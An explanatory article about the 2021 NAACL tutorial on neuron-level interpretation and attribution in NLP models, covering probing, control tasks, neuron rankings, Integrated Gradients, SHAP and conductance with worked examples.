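# The NAACL 2021 tutorial on fine-grained interpretation and causation analysis in deep NLP models

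## What was the tutorial, and what survives of it?

On 6 June 2021 four researchers taught a half-day tutorial called "Fine-grained Interpretation and Causation Analysis in Deep NLP Models" at NAACL, the conference of the North American Chapter of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). Natural language processing (NLP) is the branch of computer science that deals with human language, including translation, summarisation and question answering. By 2021 nearly all of its leading systems were neural networks, which learn from examples and store what they learn in millions of numerical weights. A person can tell very little from reading those weights, so researchers have developed a field called interpretability to study what happens inside the networks. The tutorial covered two tasks in that field: working out what single units inside a language model encode, and measuring how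 much each input word and each unit contributes to a prediction.

Hassan Sajjad, Fahim Dalvi and Nadir Durrani worked at the Qatar Computing Research Institute in Doha. They had been publishing on individual units in language and translation models since 2019 and had started NeuroX, a toolkit for this work, with colleagues at MIT. Narine Kokhlikyan worked on interpretability in the PyTorch team at Facebook AI and was first author of the paper on Captum, a library that scores the contributions of inputs and units. The two halves of the tutorial closely match these two specialities.

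The tutorial chairs of four conferences selected tutorials jointly that year. They received 35 proposals, according to NAACL (2021), and picked six for NAACL. The whole event took place online. NAACL's *Tutorials* (2021) lists the session from 8 a.m. to noon Pacific time, alongside four other tutorials, as a pre-recorded video with questions and answers.

The fullest record of what the presenters intended is their proceedings paper, *Fine-grained Interpretation and Causation Analysis in Deep NLP Models* (Sajjad, Kokhlikyan and colleagues, 2021). They asked participants to know basic deep learning and to have some acquaintance with ELMo and BERT, two language models from 2018 that other researchers routinely adapted to their own tasks. They recommended Python, PyTorch and the Transformers software library for the practical parts, and expected no knowledge of interpretability research.

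### The basic terms, on one sentence of text

When the base version of BERT processes the sentence "The acting saved a dull plot", it first turns each word into a list of 768 numbers. Twelve layers then rework these lists one after another, and in each layer every word's list takes in something from the lists of the other words. By the ninth layer, the list for "saved" differs from the list the same word would have in "We saved money". The list for "saved" at layer nine is the word's *representation* at that layer.

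A *neuron* is one position in the list, say the 412th, and its *activation* is the number at that position for a particular word. The activation might be 2.3 on "saved" and 0.1 on "plot" (invented figures). By this definition, the twelve layers have 12 × 768 = 9,216 neurons, but the count depends on the definition. On a later poster, Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi (2022) defined a neuron as the output of a single dimension from any component of the network, which includes the attention mechanism, the part that moves information between words.

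To find out whether layer nine holds information about parts of speech, researchers usually use a *probe*, a small classifier that reads the model's activations. *Interpretability and Analysis in Neural NLP* (Belinkov, Gehrmann and Pavlick, 2020), a separate tutorial, describes the method in its slides. Researchers start with a corpus in which each word carries a label $z$, here its part of speech. They run the corpus through the model and keep the representations $h = f_l(x)$, where $f_l(x)$ is the model's output at layer $l$ on a text $x$. They then train a separate classifier $g$ to predict $z$ from $h$ alone. For "saved", $g$ receives 768 numbers and should return "verb". The accuracy of $g$ is a proxy for how well the representation encodes the property.

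The same idea has a form in information theory:

$$I(h;z) = H(z) - H(z \mid h)$$

$H(z)$ is the uncertainty about the label before the representation is known, and $H(z \mid h)$ is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. If four parts of speech were equally common, $H(z)$ would be 2 bits. A probe that left only 0.5 bits of uncertainty would show that the representation carries at least 1.5 bits about part of speech. Probing does not change BERT's weights, and the probe's success does not show whether BERT uses that information.

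*Attribution* starts from a prediction instead. Suppose someone has trained BERT further to sort film reviews into good and bad, and it gives "The acting saved a dull plot" a probability of 0.8 of being a good review, against 0.5 for a blank input, which serves as the *baseline*. An attribution method divides the difference of 0.3 among the words, for example +0.4 for "saved", −0.2 for "dull" and +0.1 for the rest. In PyTorch's *Captum*, as in most such software, a positive score means that the word contributed to the prediction, a negative score means that it counted against it, and the size of the score shows how strongly. Some methods can score neurons in the same way.

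### The gap between representations and predictions

Sajjad and colleagues thought that two established lines of research were each incomplete. Representation analysis studies whole vectors, mostly with probes. It can establish that layer nine encodes "saved" as a verb, but a probe that uses all 768 numbers at once does not show which of them matter or what caused a prediction. Behavioural analysis tests the model on constructed examples without examining its internals. For instance, one could replace "saved" with "ruined" and check that the model's prediction about the film flips. This shows what the model does, but usually not how particular words or internal components influenced the prediction.

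Belinkov and colleagues, who taught probing, had already made this complaint about probes in 2020. They told their audience that the common set-up measures only a correlation between a representation and a property. They cited studies in which probe accuracy was unrelated to the model's performance on its actual task, or even moved in the opposite direction.

From this gap the NAACL presenters drew four research questions:

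1. How is knowledge distributed across the components of a model?
2. Which of the things a model has learned does it use for a specific prediction?
3. If one inhibits specific knowledge inside the model, do the predictions change?
4. How do choices of model design and optimisation affect what the model knows?

They also had practical reasons for studying neurons. If a few hundred neurons are enough for a task, an engineer can discard the rest and use a smaller set of features. If particular neurons encode gender or race, an engineer could try to reduce the model's bias by manipulating them. Sajjad and colleagues cited early work of both kinds and wrote that such studies were leading towards fairer and more environmentally friendly models, which was a large claim to base on a handful of papers.

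The planned timetable came to 185 minutes of the four-hour slot.

| Part | Minutes | Breakdown |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction | 15 | motivation, forms of interpretation, scope |
| Fine-grained interpretation | 90 | methods 30, evaluation 15, findings 30, practical 15 |
| Causation analysis | 60 | methods 30, evaluation 10, practical 20 |
| Concept-based interpretation of predictions | 10 | combining neuron analysis with causation analysis |
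| Discussion | 10 | open challenges, future directions |

Neuron analysis took up almost half the scheduled time and had the only block for findings. The causation part covered methods, evaluation and a practical session, with no time set aside for what attribution had revealed about language models. That probably reflects the state of the work in 2021, when neuron analysis had produced results about where networks encode grammar, while attribution was mostly a set of algorithms to run on one's own model.

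The ten minutes for concept-based interpretation are more significant, because that part was meant to bring the tutorial's two halves together and took up only about a twentieth of the programme. Answering questions 2 and 3 requires both halves. To say that the review classifier relied on its knowledge of verbs, one has to know which neurons encode verbs and whether the verdict depends on them. Some of this could have come up earlier, since the presenters listed ablation (switching neurons off to see what breaks) among the ways to evaluate a neuron method. I would guess that there was not yet much to teach about combining the two halves, since the presenters themselves described the part as one that would "aim to bridge the gap".

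The reading list has the same two halves. It recommends two surveys for an overview, Belinkov and Glass on analysis methods in NLP and Danilevsky et al. on explainable AI for language. It lists four papers on neurons, by Bau et al., Dalvi et al., Mu and Andreas, and Suau et al. The three Qatar presenters co-authored the Bau and Dalvi papers, so a newcomer who followed the list would have learned about the field largely from the presenters' perspective. For causation analysis, the list starts with Lundberg and Lee's 2017 paper on SHAP, a method that uses game theory to divide credit among inputs. Five more papers follow, including those that introduced Integrated Gradients and LIME, two other widely used methods for scoring inputs.

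### The two tutorials of 2020

ACL conferences had hosted two earlier tutorials on interpretability, both in 2020. Belinkov and colleagues gave one on 5 July and wrote that no previous tutorial at these conferences had covered the topic. It consisted of a pre-recorded talk and two live sessions, and its three main parts were structural analysis with probes, behavioural studies with test suites, and interactive visualisation.

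Much of the part on probes was about their limits. A probe may simply memorise labels, so its accuracy needs a baseline. For this, Belinkov and colleagues taught control tasks, in which every word type gets a random label that only the probe could have learned. They also discussed an objection from Pimentel and colleagues that, under mild assumptions, a representation contains exactly as much information about a property as the text it came from, or $I(h;z) = I(x;z)$. A sufficiently powerful probe would then find the same amount in every layer, and we would learn nothing about the network from the result. The presenters replied that the information is still easier to extract from some representations than from others. This seems right, but it means that a probe measures how easily a chosen kind of classifier can extract the information, not whether the information is present.

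Sajjad and colleagues summed up the ACL tutorial as representation analysis and behavioural studies. That fairly describes its main emphasis, but it leaves out the visualisation part, which covered neuron activations and saliency measures, and a passage on interventions. In that passage, Belinkov and colleagues described how the Bau paper found important neurons in a translation model and changed the tense of a translation by shifting their activations. They also presented a study by Vig and colleagues that traced gender bias through neurons and attention heads. A tutorial audience had therefore heard the idea of moving from single neurons to causes eleven months before NAACL, though only as a remedy for the weaknesses of probes.

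Their description of the other tutorial needs correcting. Eric Wallace, Matt Gardner and Sameer Singh taught it on 19 November 2020 at EMNLP, another of the large NLP conferences, and in the proceedings paper Sajjad and colleagues called it "solely focused on behavioral studies", meaning tests on constructed examples. The contents were quite different. Wallace, Gardner and Singh (2020), in *Interpreting Predictions of NLP Models*, announced a thorough study of explanations for individual predictions, with four kinds of method:

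- saliency maps, which highlight the words that mattered to a prediction
- input perturbations, which alter or delete words and record the effect
- adversarial attacks, which look for edits that make the model fail
- influence functions, which estimate which training examples lie behind a prediction

Only the adversarial attacks look much like behavioural testing. Wagner (2021), who summarised the tutorial from its video, put the running time at 4 hours 27 minutes, long enough to treat all of this properly.

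In *A Quick Tour of NLP Explainability*, a lecture at the University of Washington, Marasović used slightly modified EMNLP slides for two parts and thanked their makers by name. One part explains gradient-based highlighting, which computes how much the output would change if a word's input vector changed by a tiny amount, then reduces the resulting derivatives to a single score, for instance by adding them up or by taking their length as a vector. The other explains influence functions as a way to find training examples whose removal would change the model's loss a lot.

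Gradient highlighting is attribution to input words, which the NAACL presenters counted as causation analysis. Their list of methods includes the 2014 saliency technique that Marasović's slides cite. The EMNLP and NAACL tutorials therefore overlapped more than a reader would expect from the proceedings paper. The NAACL tutorial added an hour and a half on what neurons encode, attribution to neurons in the hidden layers, and methods that score interactions between features. Its outline does not include influence functions, however.

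### The paper, the preprint and the recording

The six-page proceedings paper, a preprint of it, and a recording of the tutorial are still available. The ACL Anthology offers the recording as a video file, and Captum's developers link to it on YouTube. The presenters of the 2020 ACL and EMNLP tutorials also published their slides.

The presenters revised the preprint on 29 May 2021, eight days before the session, and its abstract differs from the one in the ACL Anthology. The preprint of *Fine-grained Interpretation and Causation Analysis in Deep NLP Models* gives the two halves the same names as the proceedings paper does. Only the conference schedule calls the neuron half "intrinsic analysis", which means the same as "fine-grained interpretation". The preprint's abstract also mentions two applications of neuron analysis, network manipulation and domain adaptation. The proceedings paper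 lists both, though it describes the first as controlling a system's behaviour. The preprint is more definite about software. Its abstract presents only NeuroX and Captum, while the proceedings paper names five toolkits and says the tutorial will walk through some of them.

The six pages, two of them mostly references, name dozens of methods but explain almost none. Three of the presenters cover the neuron half much more fully in *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi, 2022), a survey of methods for discovering and understanding neurons. Their poster from the same year lists the criteria by which they classify these methods, including whether the interpretation has any connection to the model's prediction.

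## How did it propose to find out what a neuron encodes?

The ninety minutes on neurons covered four groups of methods, which Sajjad and colleagues called visualisation, corpus selection, neuron probing and unsupervised methods. In visualisation, a researcher looks at a neuron's activations on running text. Corpus selection involves searching a labelled corpus for whatever activates the neuron. Neuron probing, the presenters' own speciality, involves training a probe and reading its weights. Unsupervised methods compare separately trained networks without any labels.

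### Looking at text and searching a corpus

For visualisation, the presenters cited work that predates BERT. In *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015) used *War and Peace* and the Linux kernel's source code to train networks that read one character at a time and carry a memory forward. They printed passages with each character coloured by the value of a single memory cell, from red at −1 to blue at +1. One cell's value started high on each line and decayed until the next line break. Another cell stayed on inside quotation marks, in one passage for about 230 characters, although the training procedure could not pass an error signal back over more than 100. Such evidence is easy to grasp, but it depends on a person looking through thousands of cells and picking out the ones that make sense.

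Corpus selection hands that search to a computer. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, first reduced each neuron to a yes-or-no signal, active or not active on a given input. They compared the signal with labelled concepts by intersection over union:

$$\mathrm{IoU}(n, C) = \frac{\text{inputs where } n \text{ is active and } C \text{ is true}}{\text{inputs where } n \text{ is active or } C \text{ is true}}$$

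Suppose a neuron is active on 800 inputs, a concept is true of 700, and both hold for 500 (invented figures). At least one holds for 1,000 inputs, so the score is 500 divided by 1,000, or 0.5. The method added to earlier work by joining concepts with AND, OR and NOT. At each step, the program keeps the ten best formulas and tests longer versions of them.

They applied this to a model for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it, or does neither. They tested neurons from its last hidden layer of 1,024 on 10,000 sentence pairs. Unit 870 tended to be active when the first sentence contained "man" and the second did not, and its output weights favoured "contradiction". Finding this crude shortcut was a real success for the method, but the fit was loose. The best five-part formula for unit 870 scored 0.123, meaning that the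 formula was true and the neuron active on about an eighth of the pairs where at least one was. Across the model, the better a formula fitted a neuron, the less accurate the model tended to be when that neuron was active (a correlation of −0.60). Mu and Andreas suggested that if a short rule about words can summarise a neuron, the neuron is probably following a spurious pattern in the training data.

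Later papers identified two limitations of the method. In *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) objected that the formulas describe only a neuron's highest activations. This objection applies mainly to the image models, where Mu and Andreas kept only the top 0.5% of activations. In the language model, they counted every activation above zero but ignored its size. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) points out that a search that keeps only a few candidates can miss the best formula, and offers an exact search.

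### Comparing networks without labels

Both the formula search and probing can find only concepts that someone has labelled. Bau, Belinkov and colleagues (2018), in *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation*, avoided labels by assuming that anything important will turn up in more than one network. They trained 18 models, three for each of five translation directions out of English and three that merely copied English. They then scored neuron $i$ of model $m$ by its strongest correlation with any neuron $j$ in any other model $m'$:

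$$\mathrm{MaxCorr}(x_i^m) = \max_{j,\; m' \neq m} \left|\rho(x_i^m, x_j^{m'})\right|$$

The correlation $\rho$ is computed over the words of a test set. The formula takes its absolute value because two networks may encode the same information with opposite signs. For example, a neuron for verb tense in an English–Arabic model correlated at 0.66 with a neuron in another Arabic model and at −0.69 with one in a French model. Its best match in the copying models was only −0.33, which makes sense if a network needs to work out tense to translate but not to copy.

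A ranking of this kind shows which neurons recur, but not what they encode. Many of the top-ranked neurons tracked a word's position in the sentence, which explained 92% of the variance of one neuron in an English–Spanish model. Erasing highly ranked neurons damaged translations far more than erasing low-ranked ones.

The "unsupervised" group was loosely defined, since it also included a probing method by Torroba Hennigen and colleagues that fits a Gaussian distribution to labelled words. In their 2022 survey, Sajjad and colleagues regrouped the field into visualisation, corpus-based, probing-based, causation-based and miscellaneous methods.

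### Probing, from activations to a ranking

The probing method comes from Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018), in *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, who called it linguistic correlation analysis. They followed the usual recipe for probes, with activations $z_i$ from a trained translation model for every word $i$ of 20,000 sentences, and labels $l_i$ from automatic taggers. Their probe was a logistic regression, which gives each label $l$ a weight for every neuron and turns the weighted sums into probabilities:

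$$P_\theta(l \mid x_i) = \frac{\exp(\theta_l \cdot z_i)}{\sum_{l'} \exp(\theta_{l'} \cdot z_i)}$$

Training looks for the weights $\theta$ that minimise this loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_i \log P_\theta(l_i \mid x_i) + \lambda_1 \lVert\theta\rVert_1 + \lambda_2 \lVert\theta\rVert_2^2$$

The sum over $i$ penalises the probe for giving the correct label a low probability. The $\lambda_1$ term (L1) adds up the absolute weights and pushes most of them to zero, which singles out a few specialised neurons. But if several neurons carry nearly the same signal, L1 tends to keep one and drop the rest. The $\lambda_2$ term (L2) adds up the squared weights and tends to share weight among correlated neurons. The elastic net combines both terms as a compromise. Dalvi and colleagues set each $\lambda$ to 0.00001 after a grid search.

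They ranked neurons for a label by the absolute value of their weights. Suppose a probe with three neurons has learned the weights 2.0, 0.5 and 0.1 for "noun". The total is 2.6, so the cumulative shares are 77%, 96% and 100%. A cut-off at a quarter of the total, which Dalvi and colleagues used to count the neurons for a property, selects only neuron 1 as a noun neuron. A cut-off at 90% selects neurons 1 and 2.

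To rank neurons for a whole set of labels, the algorithm starts with the top neurons for each label that together make up a small share of that label's total weight. It then gradually raises the share and adds new neurons to the end of the list. If the weights for "verb" are 0.2, 0.1 and 1.7, a share of 50% adds neuron 1 for nouns and neuron 3 for verbs. Neuron 2 comes last, although it ranked second for nouns. One weakness of the procedure is that weights depend on the scale of the activations. A neuron whose activations are ten times larger has the same effect on the probe with a tenth of the weight.

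The neurons ranked highest for a property often seemed to encode it. The ten words that most activated one neuron were nine names of months and "presidential". Closed classes of words, such as months, took only a few neurons to encode, while nouns and verbs took dozens.

To check the ranking, Dalvi and colleagues kept 10% of the neurons and set the others to zero. On English parts of speech, the probe's accuracy fell from 93.5% to 69.8% when they kept the top-ranked 10% and to 15.8% when they kept the bottom-ranked 10%. When they trained a new probe on each group, accuracy was 89.1% with the top neurons and 80.6% with the bottom ones. The lowest-ranked neurons still held most of the information a classifier needs, so a high rank does not mean that the information is found only in the high-ranked neurons.

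### Control tasks

Another problem is that a probe could score close to 93.5% by recognising words and memorising their tags. A program that gives each word its most frequent tag, without any neural network, scored 91.6% on the same test.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced the control tasks that the 2020 ACL tutorial taught. In their version for parts of speech, each word gets one of 45 tags at random and keeps it in every sentence, so "saved" might always be tag 17. They then defined a probe's selectivity:

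$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

A linear probe on ELMo's representations scored 97.2% on real tags and 71.2% on random ones, a difference, or selectivity, of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The larger probe was 0.1 points more accurate on real tags, but it could have learned almost any labelling. Selectivity can also change a conclusion about the model. ELMo's first layer was 0.6 points more accurate than its second on parts of speech, but the second was 5.4 points more selective.

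Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, agreed that probes need controls but objected to this control task. In real English, "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag. The best model for the task therefore only memorises, and the task is not much like language. This criticism is fair if selectivity is taken as a measure of linguistic knowledge, but the control task is still useful for testing whether a probe relies on memorisation.

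Researchers still use the idea and have adapted it to other shortcuts. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability, defines selectivity as Hewitt and Liang did. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), the likely shortcut is a state's position in the model's written-out reasoning, because early states succeed more often when the researchers transplant them into another run. One of its controls therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, probes trained on the real labels beat these controls by an average of 0.284 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B.

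### How many neurons are enough?

The presenters could draw on two studies from 2020 for their half hour of findings. Both studies concern models that are now mainly of historical interest.

In *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models* (2020), Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues compared BERT with three other models: XLNet, which has the same size but a different training objective, the recurrent ELMo, and a transformer version of ELMo (T-ELMo). They joined each model's layers, including the embedding layer, into one vector, which for BERT has 13 × 768 = 9,984 neurons. They trained a probe on all the neurons, ranked them, and then trained new probes on the top 1%, 2% and so on, until accuracy came within half a point of the full probe's.

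| Task | BERT | XLNet | T-ELMo | ELMo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All neurons | 9,984 | 9,984 | 7,168 | 3,072 |
| Parts of speech | 400 (4%) | 400 (4%) | 430 (6%) | 368 (12%) |
| Semantic tags | 400 (4%) | 400 (4%) | 716 (10%) | 307 (10%) |
| Phrase chunks | 1,000 (10%) | 1,000 (10%) | 860 (12%) | 983 (32%) |
| Detailed syntactic tags | 1,500 (15%) | 1,500 (15%) | 2,365 (33%) | 1,014 (33%) |

Predicting syntax took more neurons than predicting word classes in every model. The classifier could also memorise less when it used fewer neurons. For parts of speech in BERT, selectivity rose from 14.5 with all neurons to 31.7 with the best 400, and accuracy on random tags fell from about 82% to 64%.

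In XLNet, ELMo and T-ELMo, the neurons for word classes were mostly in the lower layers and those for detailed syntax were near the top. BERT, by contrast, had useful neurons in every layer. Different properties shared fewer neurons in XLNet than in the other models.

The ranking was much less informative for detailed syntax than for parts of speech. When Durrani and colleagues zeroed all but 20% of BERT's neurons, the probe for parts of speech scored 90.2% with the top 20% and 28.5% with a random 20%. For detailed syntactic tags, the scores were 75.1% and 71.1%. They took this to suggest that complex information is spread redundantly over the network. If so, a list of the "top" syntax neurons is not very meaningful.

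Dalvi, Sajjad and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing Redundancy in Pretrained Transformer Models*, measured the redundancy directly. They recorded every neuron of BERT and XLNet on about 44,000 words and grouped neurons whose activations rose and fell together, using the distance

$$d(x, y) = 1 - |\mathrm{corr}(x, y)|$$

Two neurons with a correlation of 0.9 or −0.9 are 0.1 apart by this measure. The researchers kept one random neuron from each group and trained classifiers on the neurons they kept. They could drop 85% of BERT's neurons and 92% of XLNet's with no loss in average accuracy across their tasks. When they grouped neurons more strictly, about 95% of the groups lay within a single layer or adjacent layers.

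They also looked for the smallest set of neurons that kept 97% of full performance on a specific task. Tagging parts of speech required 290 neurons in BERT, while judging whether two questions mean the same thing required ten. The comparison is not quite even, because they fine-tuned the model first for whole-sentence tasks, which could have concentrated the relevant information in a few neurons.

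A neuron is "redundant" here if a classifier reading BERT's activations can do without it, though BERT's own later layers may still depend on it. Dalvi and colleagues reduced the computation needed to run the model by stopping it early. For parts of speech, they used only the embedding layer and two more, which cut the parameters in use from 110 million to 37 million. They then selected 300 neurons, and accuracy fell from 95.2% to 93.9%.

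### What NeuroX automates

These studies all extract activations, match them to words, train probes and sort weights. *NeuroX* (Dalvi, Nortonsmith and colleagues, 2018) introduced a toolkit that does this for any neural model. It could rank neurons within one model, by their correlation across models, or against labelled properties. *NeuroX Library for Neuron Analysis of Deep NLP Models* (Dalvi, Durrani and Sajjad, 2023) describes an expanded library that offers many more methods through a single programming interface and adds tools for preparing data and evaluating results. Users can therefore run several rankings on the same activations, which matters because the rankings often disagree.

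### A good probe and a good ranking

The usual test of a ranking was to train a probe on the top neurons and report its accuracy. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, argued that this confuses two things, because a strong probe can score well on badly chosen neurons. They separated them by pairing each ranking with probes that had not produced it. The rankings came from the linear method of Dalvi and colleagues, from the Gaussian method, and from a simple new one called Probeless, which trains no classifier at all. Probeless takes a neuron's average activation for each label and adds up the differences:

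$$r = \sum_{z, z'} |q(z) - q(z')|$$

Here $q(z)$ is the average for label $z$. A neuron that averages 1.4 on singular words and 0.2 on plural ones has a difference of 1.2, so it ranks above a neuron that averages 0.9 and 0.8, which has a difference of 0.1.

They also tested each ranking in reverse, and a random order. Across 156 combinations of language, grammatical attribute and layer in a multilingual BERT, almost half gave the expected result, with the top-ranked neurons performing best, random ones in the middle and the reversed ranking worst. In the rest, the choice of probe could affect the results more than the ranking did. Sometimes the Gaussian probe did better with random or even reverse-ranked neurons than the linear probe did with its own top-ranked neurons, and sometimes the opposite happened. The Gaussian probe was also less selective, so part of its success was memorisation.

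The rankings are still informative. With the probe held fixed, top-ranked neurons usually did better than random ones, and random ones did better than bottom-ranked ones. The linear probe, which the presenters preferred, was more selective and stable than the Gaussian one, but for small sets it did better with the neurons the Gaussian method chose than with its own. A list of the 50 neurons for gender therefore depends partly on the method used to choose them. Antverg and Belinkov also objected that a model may not use the information it encodes. Testing that requires causal experiments.

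In *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models* (2023), Fan, Dalvi and colleagues accepted the criticism of probe accuracy and supported it with a result of their own. A new classifier trained on 100 random neurons of a BERT layer reached 92% accuracy on parts of speech, against 95 to 98% for 100 neurons chosen by the four methods they tested this way. They proposed instead to score each method from 0 to 1 by its agreement with a ranking pooled across methods, on the assumption that neurons selected by several methods are more likely to be right. Probeless scored highest at 0.53, followed by the presenters' elastic-net method at 0.51 and a probe with only the L1 penalty at 0.47. The Gaussian method scored 0.17 and a random order 0.02.

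Only the best-matched pairs of methods reached the overlap of over 60% reported in the abstract. Probeless and the elastic net shared up to 66% of their top neurons, and the elastic net and L1 up to 64%, while the L2 probe shared at most 29% with any other method. Agreement between similar methods is also weak evidence. The elastic net includes the L1 penalty, so those two are almost bound to agree. Fan and colleagues acknowledged that a "lobby" of similar methods could skew the vote, and three of the four researchers had helped develop one of the leading methods. Probeless works quite differently, so its strong results are more persuasive.

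### Is the neuron the right unit?

All these methods assume that it makes sense to ask what one neuron encodes. Polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated concepts, cast doubt on that assumption. When Mu and Andreas inspected 128 neurons of an image model by hand, they judged 31% to be polysemantic. If a neuron responds to both nouns and dates, a ranking for "noun" may put it near the top without showing that it also responds to dates. Fan and colleagues conceded that none of their methods explicitly looks for polysemantic neurons, and that only the elastic net could in theory find both neurons with one function and neurons with several.

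For some years the standard view was that neurons usually mix concepts, and researchers turned to tools that split activations into cleaner features. Two publications have since reopened the question. Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire estimated in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that roughly 90% of the neurons in one open language model have a single main job, if positive and negative activations are treated separately. Anthropic's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (November 2026) found that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once.

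Cammarata's proviso about signs applies to the tutorial's methods. In 2018, Dalvi and colleagues showed a neuron that was strongly positive on present-tense verbs such as "supports" and strongly negative on past forms such as "misappropriated". If positive and negative activations are counted separately, the neuron has two clear functions. But a linear probe gives it only one weight per label to cover both, and ranking neurons by absolute weight discards the sign of that weight.

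However, the new results may not fully apply to the neurons the tutorial discussed. Interpretability researchers now mostly use "neuron" for a unit inside a layer's feed-forward block, where the network applies a non-linear function to each unit separately. Durrani and colleagues meant a dimension of the layer's output, which adds together contributions from many such units. Finding interpretable neurons in the newer sense would support the tutorial's general approach, but it would not show that, for example, the 412th dimension of BERT's ninth-layer output has a meaning of its own.

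## How are predictions attributed to words and neurons, and what does Captum do?

The second half of the tutorial covered ways to trace a particular prediction back to the words and neurons that contributed to it, which a ranking of verb neurons cannot do. Sajjad and colleagues named four basic methods (saliency, Integrated Gradients, layer conductance and SHAP) and three newer ones that account for interactions.

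The methods are easiest to compare on a network small enough to work out by hand. This invented one has two inputs and two hidden neurons:

$$h_1 = x_1 x_2, \qquad h_2 = x_1, \qquad f = h_1 + h_2$$

At the input (2, 3), the neurons have the values 6 and 2, so the output is 8. The baseline is (0, 0), where the output is 0. Suppose $x_1$ is the strength of "good" in a film review and $x_2$ the strength of "very". "Good" alone adds 2 to the output, "very" alone adds nothing, and the two together add 8.

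### Saliency and Integrated Gradients

Saliency is the derivative of the output with respect to each input, $\partial f / \partial x_i$. Here the derivatives are $x_2 + 1 = 4$ and $x_1 = 2$. These are rates of change, so they do not divide the output of 8 between the inputs. A common adjustment multiplies each derivative by its input, which gives 8 and 6. These add up to 14, which is too high because the product $x_1 x_2 = 6$ is counted in full for both inputs.

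Gradients can also miss an input altogether. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, gave the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and is flat after that. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, although $x$ is the only thing that raised the output. Their solution, Integrated Gradients, averages the gradient along a straight line from the baseline $x'$ to the input $x$:

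$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

In the example, the line runs through the points $(2\alpha, 3\alpha)$, where the gradient is $(3\alpha + 1,\ 2\alpha)$. The scores are therefore

$$\mathrm{IG}_1 = 2\int_0^1 (3\alpha + 1)\, d\alpha = 5, \qquad \mathrm{IG}_2 = 3\int_0^1 2\alpha\, d\alpha = 3$$

The attributions add up to 8, the difference between the network's output for the input and its output for the baseline. This property, called completeness, holds for any network smooth enough to integrate.

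Software approximates the integral with a sum over a number of steps. With the simple sum in the 2017 paper, 4 steps give 5.75 and 3.75, a total of 9.5. With 20 steps the total is 8.3, and with 300 it is 8.02. Users can therefore check whether the scores add up to the total that completeness requires, and use more steps if they do not. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps were usually enough, but used 100 to 1,000 for a translation model.

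The straight line is one of many possible paths. Raising $x_1$ to 2 first and then $x_2$ to 3 gives scores of 2 and 6, while the reverse order gives 8 and 0, and both pairs also add up to 8. Sundararajan and colleagues proved that the straight line is the only single path that always treats interchangeable inputs alike. Later proofs reached the same formula from other assumptions, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that each of these proofs fixes the type of method and the path in advance.

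### Shapley values and SHAP

Averaging over the two orders, (2, 6) and (8, 0), gives 5 and 3 again. This average is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 as a fair way to divide the winnings of a cooperative game among its players. For $n$ inputs in a set $N$, the formula is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n - |S| - 1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\bigr]$$

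where $f(S)$ is the output when the inputs in $S$ have their actual values and the rest are absent. The fraction is the share of orderings in which exactly the inputs in $S$ come before $i$.

Integrated Gradients and Shapley values give the same result here because both split the product equally. They differ for the smaller of two numbers, $\min(x_1, x_2)$, at the input (1, 3) with a zero baseline. Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$ because it determines the output along the whole line from the baseline to the input, while the Shapley value gives each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues, who were promoting their own method, called the preference for either answer "somewhat subjective".

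In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) brought Shapley values and several existing methods into one framework, SHAP. They considered explanations that give each feature a score and add the scores up, and they required three properties. The scores, plus a constant for the model's output when nothing is known about the input, must sum to the model's actual output. An absent feature must score zero. If the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whichever other features are present, its score must not fall. Shapley values are the only scores that satisfy all three.

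Defining what it means for a feature to be "absent" is difficult. SHAP uses the model's expected output given the features that are present. This is hard to compute, so the usual approximations assume that features are independent, although words in a sentence are not. Computing exact Shapley values is also slow, since a sentence of 20 words has more than a million subsets. Kernel SHAP instead evaluates the model on a sample of subsets and fits a weighted linear regression, whose coefficients approximate the Shapley values.

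### Conductance, or credit through neurons

Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, extended Integrated Gradients to hidden neurons by using the chain rule. The conductance of a neuron $y$ is the part of the inputs' credit that passes through it:

$$\mathrm{Cond}^y(x) = \sum_i (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial y}\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

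with the derivatives taken along the same straight line. In the example, each cell shows how much of an input's credit passes through a neuron.

| | Through $h_1$ | Through $h_2$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| $x_2$ | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 6 | 2 | 8 |

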